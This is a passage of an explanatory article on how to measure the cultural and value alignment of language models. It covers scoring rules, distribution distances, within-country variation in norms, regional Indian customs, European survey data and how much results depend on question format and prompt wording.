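Statisticians avoid this with a proper scoring rule, under which no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities. Under one such rule, the model gives a probability for every option. Its score for each respondent is twice the probability it gave that person's answer, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. On the example question, a model that reports the true shares averages 0.26, while one that gives "agree" a probability of 1 averages 2 × 0.4 − 1, or −0.20.

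### Comparing whole distributions

Another approach, used in GlobalOpinionQA, is to measure the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the population's. The simplest measure, total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two match. It ignores how far apart the options are. If the distributions match except that 20% of the model's answers are "strongly agree" instead of "agree", the distance is 0.2, and it would be the same if those answers were "strongly disagree".

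Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps the answers have to move along the scale, so the same two errors come to 0.2 and 0.6. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates it for the survey's ten-point scales with the formula

W = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

where F_P(k) and F_Q(k) are the shares of people and of model answers at option *k* or below. Researchers often divide the result by the number of options minus one, which gives a figure between 0 and 1.

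The table applies the two distances and KorNAT's first score to the example question. For the distances, lower is better.

| Model's answers | First score | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "agree" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Always "neutral" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 20% for each option | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Same shares as the population | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

On both distances, a model that knows nothing about Korea and spreads its answers evenly scores better than one that always gives the most common answer. This makes a raw distance hard to interpret, and *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that it's hard to tell whether a distance is large without a baseline.

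*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) uses an even spread of answers across the options as its baseline. A model gets 100 for matching the spread of people's answers exactly and 0 for doing only as well as the baseline. The benchmark combines 20 datasets of human answers and asks chat models for a percentage for each option, so that one reply can express disagreement among people. Of the 45 models tested, which are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, and ten scored below zero. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, improved predictions on questions where people agreed and worsened them where people were divided, a finding still relevant to the choice of scoring rule.

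If a benchmark collects only one answer per question, even the best model will be some distance from a divided population. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 21,008 responses to 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, which works out to one answer per question for each model, prompt and country. The average distances ranged from 0.270 to 0.348 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the example question, the best possible single answer has a Wasserstein distance of 0.25 on the same scale, so much of these distances could come from disagreement among people rather than from the models' mistakes.

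A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four small models with World Values Survey respondents. When Llama 3 gave only numerical scores, sampling many answers instead of taking the most likely one brought its averages closer to Americans' (the mean squared difference fell from 0.098 to 0.073). But its distributions moved further away, with Kullback-Leibler divergence rising from 1.71 to 2.99. Kullback-Leibler divergence heavily penalises a model for almost never giving an answer that many people give.

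All of these methods score each question separately, so they ignore how answers go together. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how much the correlations between answers differed between populations, and found distances between countries of 0.64 to 0.95. A Mistral model's average answers were about as close to Americans' as another Western country's were, but its correlation distance was 1.62. Its answers were much more strongly correlated than people's are, so it could match average American opinion on every question and still not answer the way a group of Americans would.

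### Alignment and diversity

Developers sometimes train models on survey answers to improve the models' cultural alignment. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested how this affects the variety of a model's answers. They trained six small open models on answers from the World Values Survey, then had them play respondents from 14 countries, given each person's age, sex, education and so on. The test covered 31 questions and 80 real respondents per country, none of whom were in the training data.

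Alignment was the similarity between each simulated person's answers and the real person's, with partial credit for near misses on ordered scales. Diversity was the average difference between simulated people from different countries. Training raised alignment in all six models, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, but diversity collapsed:

| | Before training | After training | Real respondents |
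|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
| Answers that match the most common human answer | 38.5% to 41.6% | 45.8% to 57.7% | 50.0% |
| Different options used per question | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |

After training, most of the models gave nearly everyone the same answer. For example, on the question of how often people attend religious services, the models mostly gave the answer that 39% of people chose, though one favoured an answer that only 6% chose.

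The alignment score rewards giving the same answer for everyone. On the example question, where 40% chose "agree", a model that always answers "agree" averages 0.75 with partial credit. A model that reproduces the population's shares without predicting which person holds which opinion averages 0.68. A model would have to predict individuals fairly well before varying its answers improved its score.

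That explains only part of the result, because the trained models didn't always choose the highest-scoring answer. Asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of real respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models defaulted to an option close to most people's views. But when more than half of people choose one option, that option always earns the most partial credit, so the models lost points by choosing a different one.

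The human diversity score of 37.9 is also a demanding target because it includes personal differences that no description of age and education could predict. A model that reproduced each country's typical answer perfectly would still fall short of it. Zhang and colleagues tested only one training method, so other methods may preserve more variety. Still, their results show that alignment can rise while variety falls sharply, which a benchmark could show by reporting both.

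### Differences between countries

A model can also estimate each country's norms fairly well and still miss how countries differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people from 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were. Each scenario paired one of 15 behaviours, such as laughing, kissing or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated the average rating in every society, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

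The models' estimates were off by 0.68 to 0.93 points on average, but they varied too little between societies, with differences only 43% to 49% as large as in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Across societies, the correlation between their estimates and the survey averages ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviours such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more about cultural differences in behaviours like kissing and flirting.

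Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia completed the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models recovered the difference between their answers, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. This is surprising because Daryani and colleagues found that recent models estimate countries' positions on the Inglehart-Welzel map quite accurately. However, the two studies measure different things. The map is based on the World Values Survey, which has been public for decades, so the models' training data probably includes a great deal about its results. Fewer people have written about whether Algerians mind someone reading a newspaper in a particular place.

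The survey is less representative than a national one. On average, 70% of each society's respondents were students, the mean age was 28, and the averages are unweighted. Eriksson and colleagues point out that averages for students alone correlate at 0.98 with those for the full sample, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because most of the full sample were students. There is better evidence from three questions about values, where the survey's country averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys. Sampling error probably accounts for part of the low correlations, but it is unlikely to explain why the models shrink the differences by half.

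### What survey questions miss

A survey can only supply answers to questions its makers are able to ask. In the 90-society study, researchers asked about kissing and flirting in only some societies. If they left these questions out where the subject is most sensitive, the answer key has gaps where the norm is likely to be strictest, and a model that badly misjudges the norm there loses no points.

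Survey respondents may also give the answer they think sounds respectable. World Values Survey respondents usually speak to an interviewer, and someone who rarely goes to church may not want to admit it to a stranger. This matters most for questions about what people do. For questions about norms, the respectable answer is still useful because it reflects what people believe others expect of them, but a benchmark should not treat it as a private opinion. One remedy is to ask people both for their own judgements and for what they think their community believes. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) keeps separate distributions for the two.

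The answer key in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* leaves out survey respondents who gave no substantive answer and recalculates the shares for everyone else. If 30% of a country's respondents decline to discuss homosexuality and 62% of the rest disapprove of it, the key records 62% disapproval, although only 43% of the people interviewed said they disapproved. The key also omits the refusals, which may reflect the country's norm as much as the answers do.

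Branco and colleagues object to all survey-based answer keys. They argue that what a group regards as its own culture often has little to do with the categories surveys use, such as education or class. For instance, the Portuguese love fado music whatever their schooling. This is a good reason not to use an opinion survey to test whether a model knows Portuguese culture in this sense. It is a weaker reason not to use one to find out what people approve of, since a list of cherished traditions wouldn't reveal that.

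The hardest problem to detect is a question that means different things in different countries. Attending religious services is a reasonable measure of devotion for a Catholic, but less so for a Buddhist who prays at a shrine at home. Two countries with the same average answer could therefore differ greatly in how religious they are. Libovický's correlations can help detect this problem, because a question that measures devotion should correlate with other religious questions in every country. A weak correlation in one country could mean that the question measures something else there, or that people there combine their beliefs differently. Only interviews about how respondents understood the question could show which explanation is right.

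## How much do norms differ within one country?

A response distribution can show that a country is divided, but not whether the country was the right unit to survey. If two Nigerians typically differ almost as much as a Nigerian and a Norwegian do, a national answer key won't predict either Nigerian's answers well. Cross-cultural psychologists have argued about this for decades, mostly using data on values rather than norms. More recent evidence comes from an Indian benchmark, a survey of 30 countries in and around Europe, and a five-country experiment on etiquette.

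### The dispute over national culture

A 1980 book by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede made it common to score countries on dimensions such as individualism. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used his framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lay within countries. Taras and colleagues argue that country can stand in for culture only if people in the same country have similar values and people in different countries have different ones. They conclude that country is often a poor proxy.

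Other estimates of the share of variation that lies between countries range widely. An earlier meta-analysis put it at 10% to 30%, while a reanalysis of Hofstede's data put it at 1% to 7%. Hofstede acknowledged a figure of 4.2%.

Taras and colleagues see historical reasons why differences between countries could be large or small. Schools, laws and media have mostly stopped at borders, which would make people within a country more alike. But colonial powers drew some borders for their own convenience, as the British did when they merged two neighbouring colonies into modern Nigeria in 1914.

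They suggest that it may be better to speak of the cultures of professions, of social classes, and of free and oppressed societies. Dividing societies into free and oppressed still mostly means grouping countries, since political freedom is largely a feature of states. In any one dataset, a grouping of whole countries can't explain more of the variation than the countries themselves do, although it may explain nearly as much with far fewer groups.

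In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) also doubt that culture determines values, but they emphasise how much people agree. They analysed data from students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Value Survey samples from 62 countries. People across countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most, and values related to autonomy, relatedness and competence ranked high nearly everywhere. Only conformity values seemed suitable for measuring culture as a system of shared meanings.

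This is a useful check on the 80% figure, which measures how much of the variation in answers lies within countries, not how many of a country's people disagree with each other. If nearly everyone in the world rates kindness at five or six out of six, almost all the variation may lie within countries even though people hardly disagree.

Minkov and Hofstede (2012) defended the nation as a real cultural unit, as did Akaliyski and colleagues (2021), who included Minkov. According to *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), Akaliyski and colleagues argue that individuals organise around national cultures, and that nationality has a stronger effect than demographic differences within a country or religions shared across the world.

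### How averages can differ when people overlap

Both sides can be right, because one is describing individuals and the other is describing averages. The between-country share of variance makes the difference precise:

between-country share = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance)

Between-country variance measures how much national averages differ from the overall average, while within-country variance measures how much people differ from their own country's average.

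Suppose adults in many countries rate how rude it is for a guest to accept food immediately, and their ratings have an overall average of 50 and a total variance of 100. If the between-country share is 10%, the variance is 10 between countries and 90 within them. The standard deviation is then √10, or about 3.2 points, for national averages and √90, or about 9.5 points, for people within a country.

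If one country is one between-country standard deviation above the overall average and another is the same distance below it, their averages are about 53.2 and 46.8, a gap of 6.3 points. If we pick one person at random from each country, the difference between their ratings will average 6.3 points, with a standard deviation of √(90 + 90), or 13.4. If ratings follow a bell curve, the person from the stricter country gives the higher rating about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

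The table repeats the calculation for other shares, always with the two countries one between-country standard deviation either side of the average.

| Between-country share | Where the figure comes from | Chance that a random person from the higher country outscores one from the lower | People in the lower country who exceed the higher country's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | Hofstede's own estimate | 62% | 34% |
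| 10% | The example above | 68% | 25% |
| 20% | Taras and colleagues | 76% | 16% |
| 30% | Top of the earlier meta-analysis's range | 82% | 10% |

National averages can still be very reliable. If a survey interviews 1,000 people in each of the two countries in the example, each average has a standard error of only 0.3 points. The 6.3-point gap is about 15 times its own standard error, so repeating the survey would almost never reverse the order. With five people from each country, the order would be wrong about 15% of the time.

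A benchmark with a good national sample can fairly test whether a model correctly identifies which of two countries has stricter norms, but it can't show that the model's answer will suit a particular person in either country.

Measurement error also lowers the share, because the calculation counts a person's inconsistent answers as variation within the country. If half of the within-country variance in the example were such noise, the true share would be 10 / (10 + 45), or 18%. This may be one reason estimates from individual survey questions, such as Hofstede's 4.2%, tend to be lower than estimates from scales that combine several questions. The share also depends on who is surveyed. Hofstede surveyed employees of a single company, IBM, who probably resembled each other more than their compatriots did.

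### Five regions of India

Most of this debate concerns general values. People might agree more about specific practices, such as what to give new parents. *Common to Whom?* tested this within India using a benchmark called INDICA, which divides the country into North, South, East, West and Central regions. The researchers used Prolific to recruit five people from each region who had spent most of their lives there. Each of the 25 answered the same 611 open-ended questions in eight domains, including food, festivals, education and traffic.

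A region had an answer to a question if at least four of its five people gave equivalent replies. The researchers used GPT-4o to make an initial match of equivalent replies, and two of them then checked every case by hand. The researchers kept the 515 questions for which at least one region had an answer.

The headline finding is that only 39.4% of questions produced agreement across all five regions. That is 52 questions out of the 132 on which every region had an answer, not out of the whole benchmark. The figures look quite different with other denominators:

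| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases where a region's five people reached agreement, across all 611 questions | 1,630 of 3,055 (53%) |
| Questions on which all five regions had an answer | 132 of 515 (26%) |
| Questions on which all five regions had the same answer, out of those 132 | 52 (39.4%) |
| Questions on which all five regions had the same answer, out of all 515 | 52 (10.1%) |
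| Agreement between two regions, when both had an answer | 60.1% (South and East) to 68.3% (North and Central) |

The 10.1% is also easy to misread, because the remaining questions don't all show regional differences. On 80 of them, every region had an answer and the answers weren't all the same, while on the other 383, people within at least one region couldn't agree. Five people from the same region failed to reach agreement in 47% of cases, so the study is at least as much about variation within regions as between them.

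The rates for each domain also use all the retained questions as their denominator, which is why even the highest is well below 39.4%. All five regions agreed on 22.6% of questions about traffic and transport, 13.8% of those about education, 6.0% of those about food and 1.8% of those about festivals and rituals. This order makes sense because people throughout India have to follow many of the same traffic rules, while distant regions don't need to coordinate their festivals. All five regions reported that cars may not have tinted windows. When asked about harvest games, southerners named jallikattu, in which young men try to hold on to a running bull, and people in Central India named kite flying.

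The researchers judged agreement between regions strictly, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about auspicious fabrics. The answers for the most common gift to new parents were jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, jewellery and sweets in Central India, and clothes in the East and West. Bangles are jewellery, so a more lenient coder might count two customs here instead of INDICA's four. The strict rule is defensible for a benchmark that tests regional detail, but it makes India look more divided than a looser one would.

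### What 25 people can support

Five people can easily misrepresent a region, as they can a country. To test whether chance alone could have produced INDICA's result, suppose that India had no regional differences and that people everywhere split 80 to 20 between two answers on every question. There would then be agreement within each of the five regions on about 23% of questions, close to the 22% that INDICA found (132 of the original 611). On those questions, all five regions would give the same answer about 96% of the time, compared with 39.4% in INDICA.

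Chance therefore probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Strict coding accounts for some of it, and the selection of the five people in each region may account for some too. Even so, differences like the one between jallikattu and kite flying are real, and the study is convincing evidence that a single national key is wrong for many Indian customs.

The evidence for any one regional answer is much weaker. South India, as INDICA defines it, includes Kerala, Karnataka, Tamil Nadu, Telangana and Andhra Pradesh, along with several smaller territories, so five people are only enough for one from each large state. Southerners gave Diwali and Pongal as the main times for discounts. Pongal is mainly a Tamil festival, so this answer may reflect Tamil Nadu more than Kerala. The researchers acknowledge that practices also vary by religion, caste, gender and urban or rural residence, which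 the analysis does not account for. Prolific's members are also more likely than most Indians to speak English and be online.

Comparisons of how much people agree within each region may be even weaker. At least four of the five people from the East agreed on an answer to 53.6% of the 515 questions, compared with 68.7% for the West, which the researchers interpret as greater diversity in the East. But the same five people answered every question, so one unusual person could have caused the gap. Suppose five people each give the usual answer 85% of the time. At least four will agree on about 84% of questions. If one of them always answers differently, the other four must all agree, and the rate drops to 52%.

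Including more people and grouping them differently would both help. With 25 people per region instead of five, a researcher could check whether southerners split by state, religion or age. INDICA's regions follow groupings from earlier Indian studies, and its data can't show whether geography divides Indian customs better than religion or class would.

### Which India do models describe?

*Common to Whom?* also tested whether models favour some regions when a question mentions only India. Eight models answered the 79 questions on which at least three regions had distinct answers, choosing among those answers without seeing which region each came from. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. If they had no preference, they would have chosen each region's answer about 20% of the time.

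| Region | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Central | 24.7% to 28.8% |
| North | 22.4% to 26.1% |
| South | 16.6% to 19.9% |
| East | 13.3% to 18.9% |
| West | 12.9% to 17.7% |

The researchers attribute the pattern to Hindi's dominance among Indian languages online, to software that breaks words from less common languages into less meaningful fragments, and to Bollywood's influence on how people imagine India. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them.

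An even split also may not be the right standard, because it gives each region the same weight although their populations differ. Uttar Pradesh, in the Hindi-speaking belt, has well over 200 million people. A model that always tried to give the most common Indian answer might reasonably choose northern and central customs more often. That would still be unhelpful to a user in Assam, but the problem would be asking for one Indian answer, not necessarily the model's knowledge.

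The sample of questions is small too. Each model answered every question 30 times, which shows how consistent its choices are but adds no new customs. With 79 questions, a 20% share has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so Central India's lead for any one model is only one or two standard errors. Central India leads for all eight models, which is some reassurance, but they answered the same questions and were probably trained on much of the same text.

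When the question did name a region, models gave fully correct answers 13.4% to 20.9% of the time and partly correct answers another 61.3% to 75.3% of the time. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 lost credit for including more than the answer key did. For example, the key for colours to avoid in West India mentions only black on auspicious holidays, but models also discussed mourning, the new moon and particular days of the week. Some of these additions may be true of West India, since a short reply from five people won't include everything they know.

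### Country and demographics in Europe

Region is only one way to divide a country. Wightman and colleagues at Ghent University compared nationality with 15 other characteristics, including education, income, occupation, religion and age. They used the latest wave of the European Social Survey, which surveyed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024.

The study asked ten models each of the survey's questions on values and opinions 20 times and took each model's most common answer. Every respondent then received an alignment score from 0 to 1 for each model, based on how close their answers were to the model's. The main analysis left out questions that any model refused every time, including one about its position on the left-right political scale.

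The models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians, whose average scores differed by about 0.09. The largest demographic gap, between Protestants and Muslims, was roughly 0.05. People who were comfortable with their household income scored about 0.04 higher than those who found it hardest to manage, and women scored about 0.01 higher than men.

Wightman and colleagues then tested how well they could predict an individual's score from country, from the 15 characteristics, and from both together:

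| Predictors | Variation in individual alignment scores explained |
|---|---|
| Country alone | 7.3% (Mistral Large) to 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6), and 15% to 22% for the other models |
| All 15 characteristics | About as much as country alone, or less |
| Both together | 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) to 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

Country therefore predicts alignment at least as well as a long list of facts about a person. Even with all these predictors included, more than half of the variation in alignment remains unexplained for every model. Two Bulgarian women of the same age, education, income and religion can still get quite different scores.

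Wightman and colleagues tested whether countries differ only because some have more graduates or more religious people. They reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same demographic mix, and the differences barely shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. This supports Akaliyski and colleagues' side of the argument, since a Swede and a Bulgarian of similar demographics still tend to differ, at least in how closely they match a model.

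When Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis on 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory of basic values, country explained much less for most of the models, both in absolute terms and compared with demographics. In these questions, respondents say how similar they are to a fictional person. The full set of questions also covered climate change, European unification and gay couples' right to adopt, and Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to such questions may reflect a country's politics and media. Nationality seems to matter more for opinions on public issues than for abstract priorities, so psychologists who study different questions can reach opposite conclusions about how much country matters from equally good data.

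These percentages measure variation in alignment with a model, not in values themselves, so they aren't directly comparable with Taras and colleagues' 20%. Two people with opposite views can be equally far from a model's answer and get the same score. A score averaged over dozens of questions also contains less noise than a single answer, which tends to raise the share of variation that country can explain. Some models, Mistral Large in particular, often choose the middle of the scale, so respondents who give moderate answers score well whatever they believe. Wightman and colleagues checked for this and found that it couldn't explain the main patterns, though it may affect some groups.

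Across most of Europe, models generally matched educated, well-off and less religious people better. Allowing these patterns to vary by country improved the predictions only moderately, except for Mistral Large. A model can therefore have a high average score for Sweden but match Swedes who are devout or struggling financially less well. Reporting scores for such groups alongside the national average could show this, provided that the benchmark's answer key comes from a survey large enough to split by group.

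### People judging their own country

The European survey measured people's own opinions, not what they expect of each other. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea asked about both in *Whose Norms?* (2026). Their framework, PACT, uses scenes in which a person's preference conflicts with a local custom. At a family dinner in Ukraine, for instance, a guest could finish the meal and compliment the host, as custom suggests, or leave a little food on the plate to signal satisfaction.

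For the human study, 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States judged 63 scenes adapted from NormAd, set in their own country, a nearby one or a distant one. They chose what they would do themselves and what most people there would consider appropriate. These are the shares of answers that favoured the personal preference over the custom, across all the scenes:

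| Participants from | What I would do | What most people would consider appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |

Brazilians were more willing to break a custom than they thought others would approve of, while South Africans were less willing. Many of the scenes took place outside Brazil and South Africa, so the table doesn't measure norms in either country.

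Participants agreed with each other least when the scene was set in their own country. Borah and colleagues conclude that familiar norms seem more negotiable, and cite psychological research showing that people see more variety in their own group than in others. If that's right, annotators who agree about a foreign country may share a simplified picture of it.

Some of the disagreement among participants judging their own country could also come from people rejecting NormAd's version of the norm. The study's instructions identified which choice followed the local custom and which followed the person's preference. A Brazilian judging a dinner in Ukraine has little else to go on and may accept the stated custom, but a Ukrainian might know that it is out of date or applies only to formal meals. Such disagreement would still be evidence against a single national answer, but it would be as much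 evidence of errors in NormAd's answer key as of differences within the country.

Agreement, measured as the share of people who chose the more popular option, also depends on group size. When three people choose between two options, agreement is always at least 67%, but with a hundred people it can be as low as 50%. If more participants judged each scene from their own country than each scene from a distant one, agreement on the home scenes would look lower for that reason alone.

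Borah and colleagues found that the country where a scene was set best predicted people's choices, followed by the participant's own country. They found no significant effect of age or gender, but their test can't rule one out. They removed one factor at a time from a statistical model and measured how much worse it fitted. Removing demographics worsened the fit by exactly 0.00, probably because a combined term containing the same information stayed in the model.

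They then put the same questions to six mostly small models. The models matched the majority answer more easily than they matched the split in people's answers. Qwen, for example, often chose the same option as most people, but it allowed personal preference in only 11.4% of its own choices and 3.4% of its judgements about what was appropriate. People allowed it about twice as often or more, depending on their country.

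Borah and colleagues also had models answer as people of different nationalities, ages and genders, and tested whether the answers varied more on the scenes that divided people. The best correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. In a larger set of tests without human answers, Llama's answers allowed personal preference most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. They required following custom most often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Some of those countries may well have stricter norms, but a Bangladeshi user who dislikes a custom would also be less likely to get an answer that presents ignoring it as an option.

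## Would the verdict survive a different question wording or a different judge?

A benchmark with a sound answer key can still give a misleading score, because the score also depends on how researchers ask the question and who grades the reply. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and researchers ask it how often a guest should refuse food. The model looks strict if the options run from "always" to "never", and relaxed if the order is reversed. Someone comparing the two results with national surveys might match the same model to two different countries.

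### Changing the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind survey-based studies of models:

- Stability: a model's cultural leaning stays the same when the format of a question changes but its meaning doesn't.
- Extrapolability: agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model answer from a particular culture's perspective.

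They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all now several generations old.

A stability test used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with human answers from 15 countries. The test varied the format by reversing the order of the options or having the model reply with an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, or about a third of a step on the four-point answer scale. Changing the format often had a larger effect than that. The true shifts may be even larger, because the formula for the effect halves the difference between two formats that have equal numbers of answers.

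Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that models might not state openly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in opposing styles, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters under varying conditions: in pairs or separately, on scales of different lengths, in the role of a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach, and with or without giving reasons first. Of the 24 combinations of dimension and condition, 14 showed a statistically significant shift. Not all of these variations are trivial, though, since a career coach may reasonably want something different from a letter than a hiring manager does, and a model that reasons first may judge the letters better.

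The verdict can also depend on how researchers extract the model's answers. Libovický had a small Mistral model justify its answers to World Values Survey questions before giving a number. When the software chose the most likely word at every step, the mean squared difference from average American answers was 0.188. When it sampled many replies instead, the difference was 0.022. By the same measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians, the furthest apart of the populations compared, differ by 0.069. Sampling therefore made the model look fairly American, while choosing the most likely word put it further from Americans than Iranians are. Libovický found that a stable estimate of this measure needed about 100 samples, whereas earlier studies typically used between one and ten.

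Some models also tend to agree with whatever they read. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. The questionnaires included statements worded both for and against the same trait. People who agreed more with one kind agreed less with the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), but models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other (0.61 to 0.81). A model with this habit would look traditional on a questionnaire whose statements all favoured tradition.

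### Predicting and steering a model's answers

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer Hofstede's 24-question survey as people from its assigned countries. They then clustered the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and again using every smaller set of dimensions. Clusters based on only a few dimensions matched the full clustering little better than chance, but with more dimensions the match rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical clusters.

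Some of that rise is inevitable, since a set of five dimensions contains all but one of the six in the full set. The test also measures how countries group together, not whether a model that matches Japan on one dimension will match it on the next. But the human survey data showed the same pattern, so even if a model's answers were perfectly stable, a benchmark on a narrow topic such as table manners couldn't establish how well the model fits a country's culture in general.

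To test steerability, Khan and colleagues prompted the models to answer the GlobalOpinionQA questions as people from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. When software optimised the prompt using half the questions as training data, the ratio fell to 1.94. By this measure, another country's survey answers would still, on average, be a better guide to a country's opinion than a model told to answer as someone from that country.

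The first ratio looks too large to be a purely cultural failure. If countries typically differ by about 0.114 on the 0-to-1 scale, a model six times that far away would be off by about 0.7 on a typical question. It would have to choose answers near the opposite end of the scale most of the time, which might also happen if it had the scale reversed. The second ratio, equivalent to about two-thirds of a step on the answer scale, is more believable. Newer models may do better, since Daryani and colleagues found that recent ones estimate countries' positions on the Inglehart-Welzel map quite accurately.

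### Leaving out the neutral option

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The original study made the model choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale.

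They interpret this as evidence that the ranking came partly from the format. That seems right, but the neutral answers don't prove that the model has no bias. Developers train models to avoid sounding prejudiced, so a model could choose the neutral answer when offered one and still favour one country when it has to choose. Each format matches a different use. An assistant that can decline to rank nationalities will probably do so, while an automated system that must allocate a scarce resource may not have that choice.

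The same issue affects KorNAT's third score, which rewards "neutral" on divided questions. Removing the neutral option would change both the models' answers and the scoring rule, so comparing the two versions couldn't show which of these had changed the models' ranking.

### Separating noise from signal

Nguyen and Ahmad measured instability separately for each model and each of the map's ten questions. They compared three quantities:

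- Sampling noise is the standard deviation of a model's answers when it receives the same prompt ten times with different random seeds.
- Prompt noise is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt, which combine three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being".
- Signal is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question.

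Their noise-to-signal ratio is:

(sampling noise + prompt noise) / signal

The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of 117 model-question pairs, meaning that the noise exceeded the difference between models. The median ratio was 0.87 and the highest was 5.56, for the Arabic-focused model AceGPT on abortion. Three other pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer.

Larger or more expensive models weren't always more consistent. GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six of the ten questions, GPT-4o-mini on two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one. But a consistent model can still give answers far from most people's. GPT-4o-mini was the most extreme of the twelve models on the self-expression axis, at 6.05 compared with GPT-4o's 3.66.

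A question can also look reliable even when individual models' answers change between versions of the prompt. Four models always gave the maximum score of 10 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, which helped keep the typical noise low. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of the 29 other versions differently from the reference prompt.

Small changes to a question's wording can also affect the result. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God", partly because AceGPT sometimes refused the survey's own wording. The median ratio for that question was 1.45. It fell to 0.95 when they went back to asking how important God is.

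The figure of 49 pairs is easy to overinterpret. Suppose the models' averages on a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 1.5, and one model has sampling noise of 0.6 and prompt noise of 1.2. Adding the two gives 1.8 and a ratio of 1.2, above the threshold. If the two are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 1.34 and a ratio of 0.89. Nguyen and Ahmad chose addition as a cautious upper bound, but it flags more pairs than the usual method would.

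The ratio also describes a single answer, but researchers can average many. In the example, the average over 30 prompts would have a standard error of only about 0.24 points if the prompts were independent and fairly represented the ways people might ask. The prompts are not independent, because ten share each tone. Even so, a benchmark can reduce this kind of noise by using many wordings, whereas researchers can't detect it with only one.

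Finally, the signal measures differences between models, not between countries. If all twelve models answered almost identically, the signal would be close to zero and even a steady model would fail. Adding one model with unusual answers would raise the signal and make the others look more reliable. Comparing the noise with the gap between two countries, much as Khan and colleagues did, would show more directly whether a model's answers are steady enough to place it nearer one country than the other.

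### Stable rankings and moving scores

Didenko and colleagues offer a partial reply. They used GYROval to test whether models keep the same order even when all their scores move. Twenty models chose between two defensible actions in 224 scenarios, which covered seven topics and four roles: giving advice, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf and judging another person's behaviour. A higher score meant more secular choices on one axis and, on the other, more "emancipative" choices, which favour autonomy and equality over obedience.

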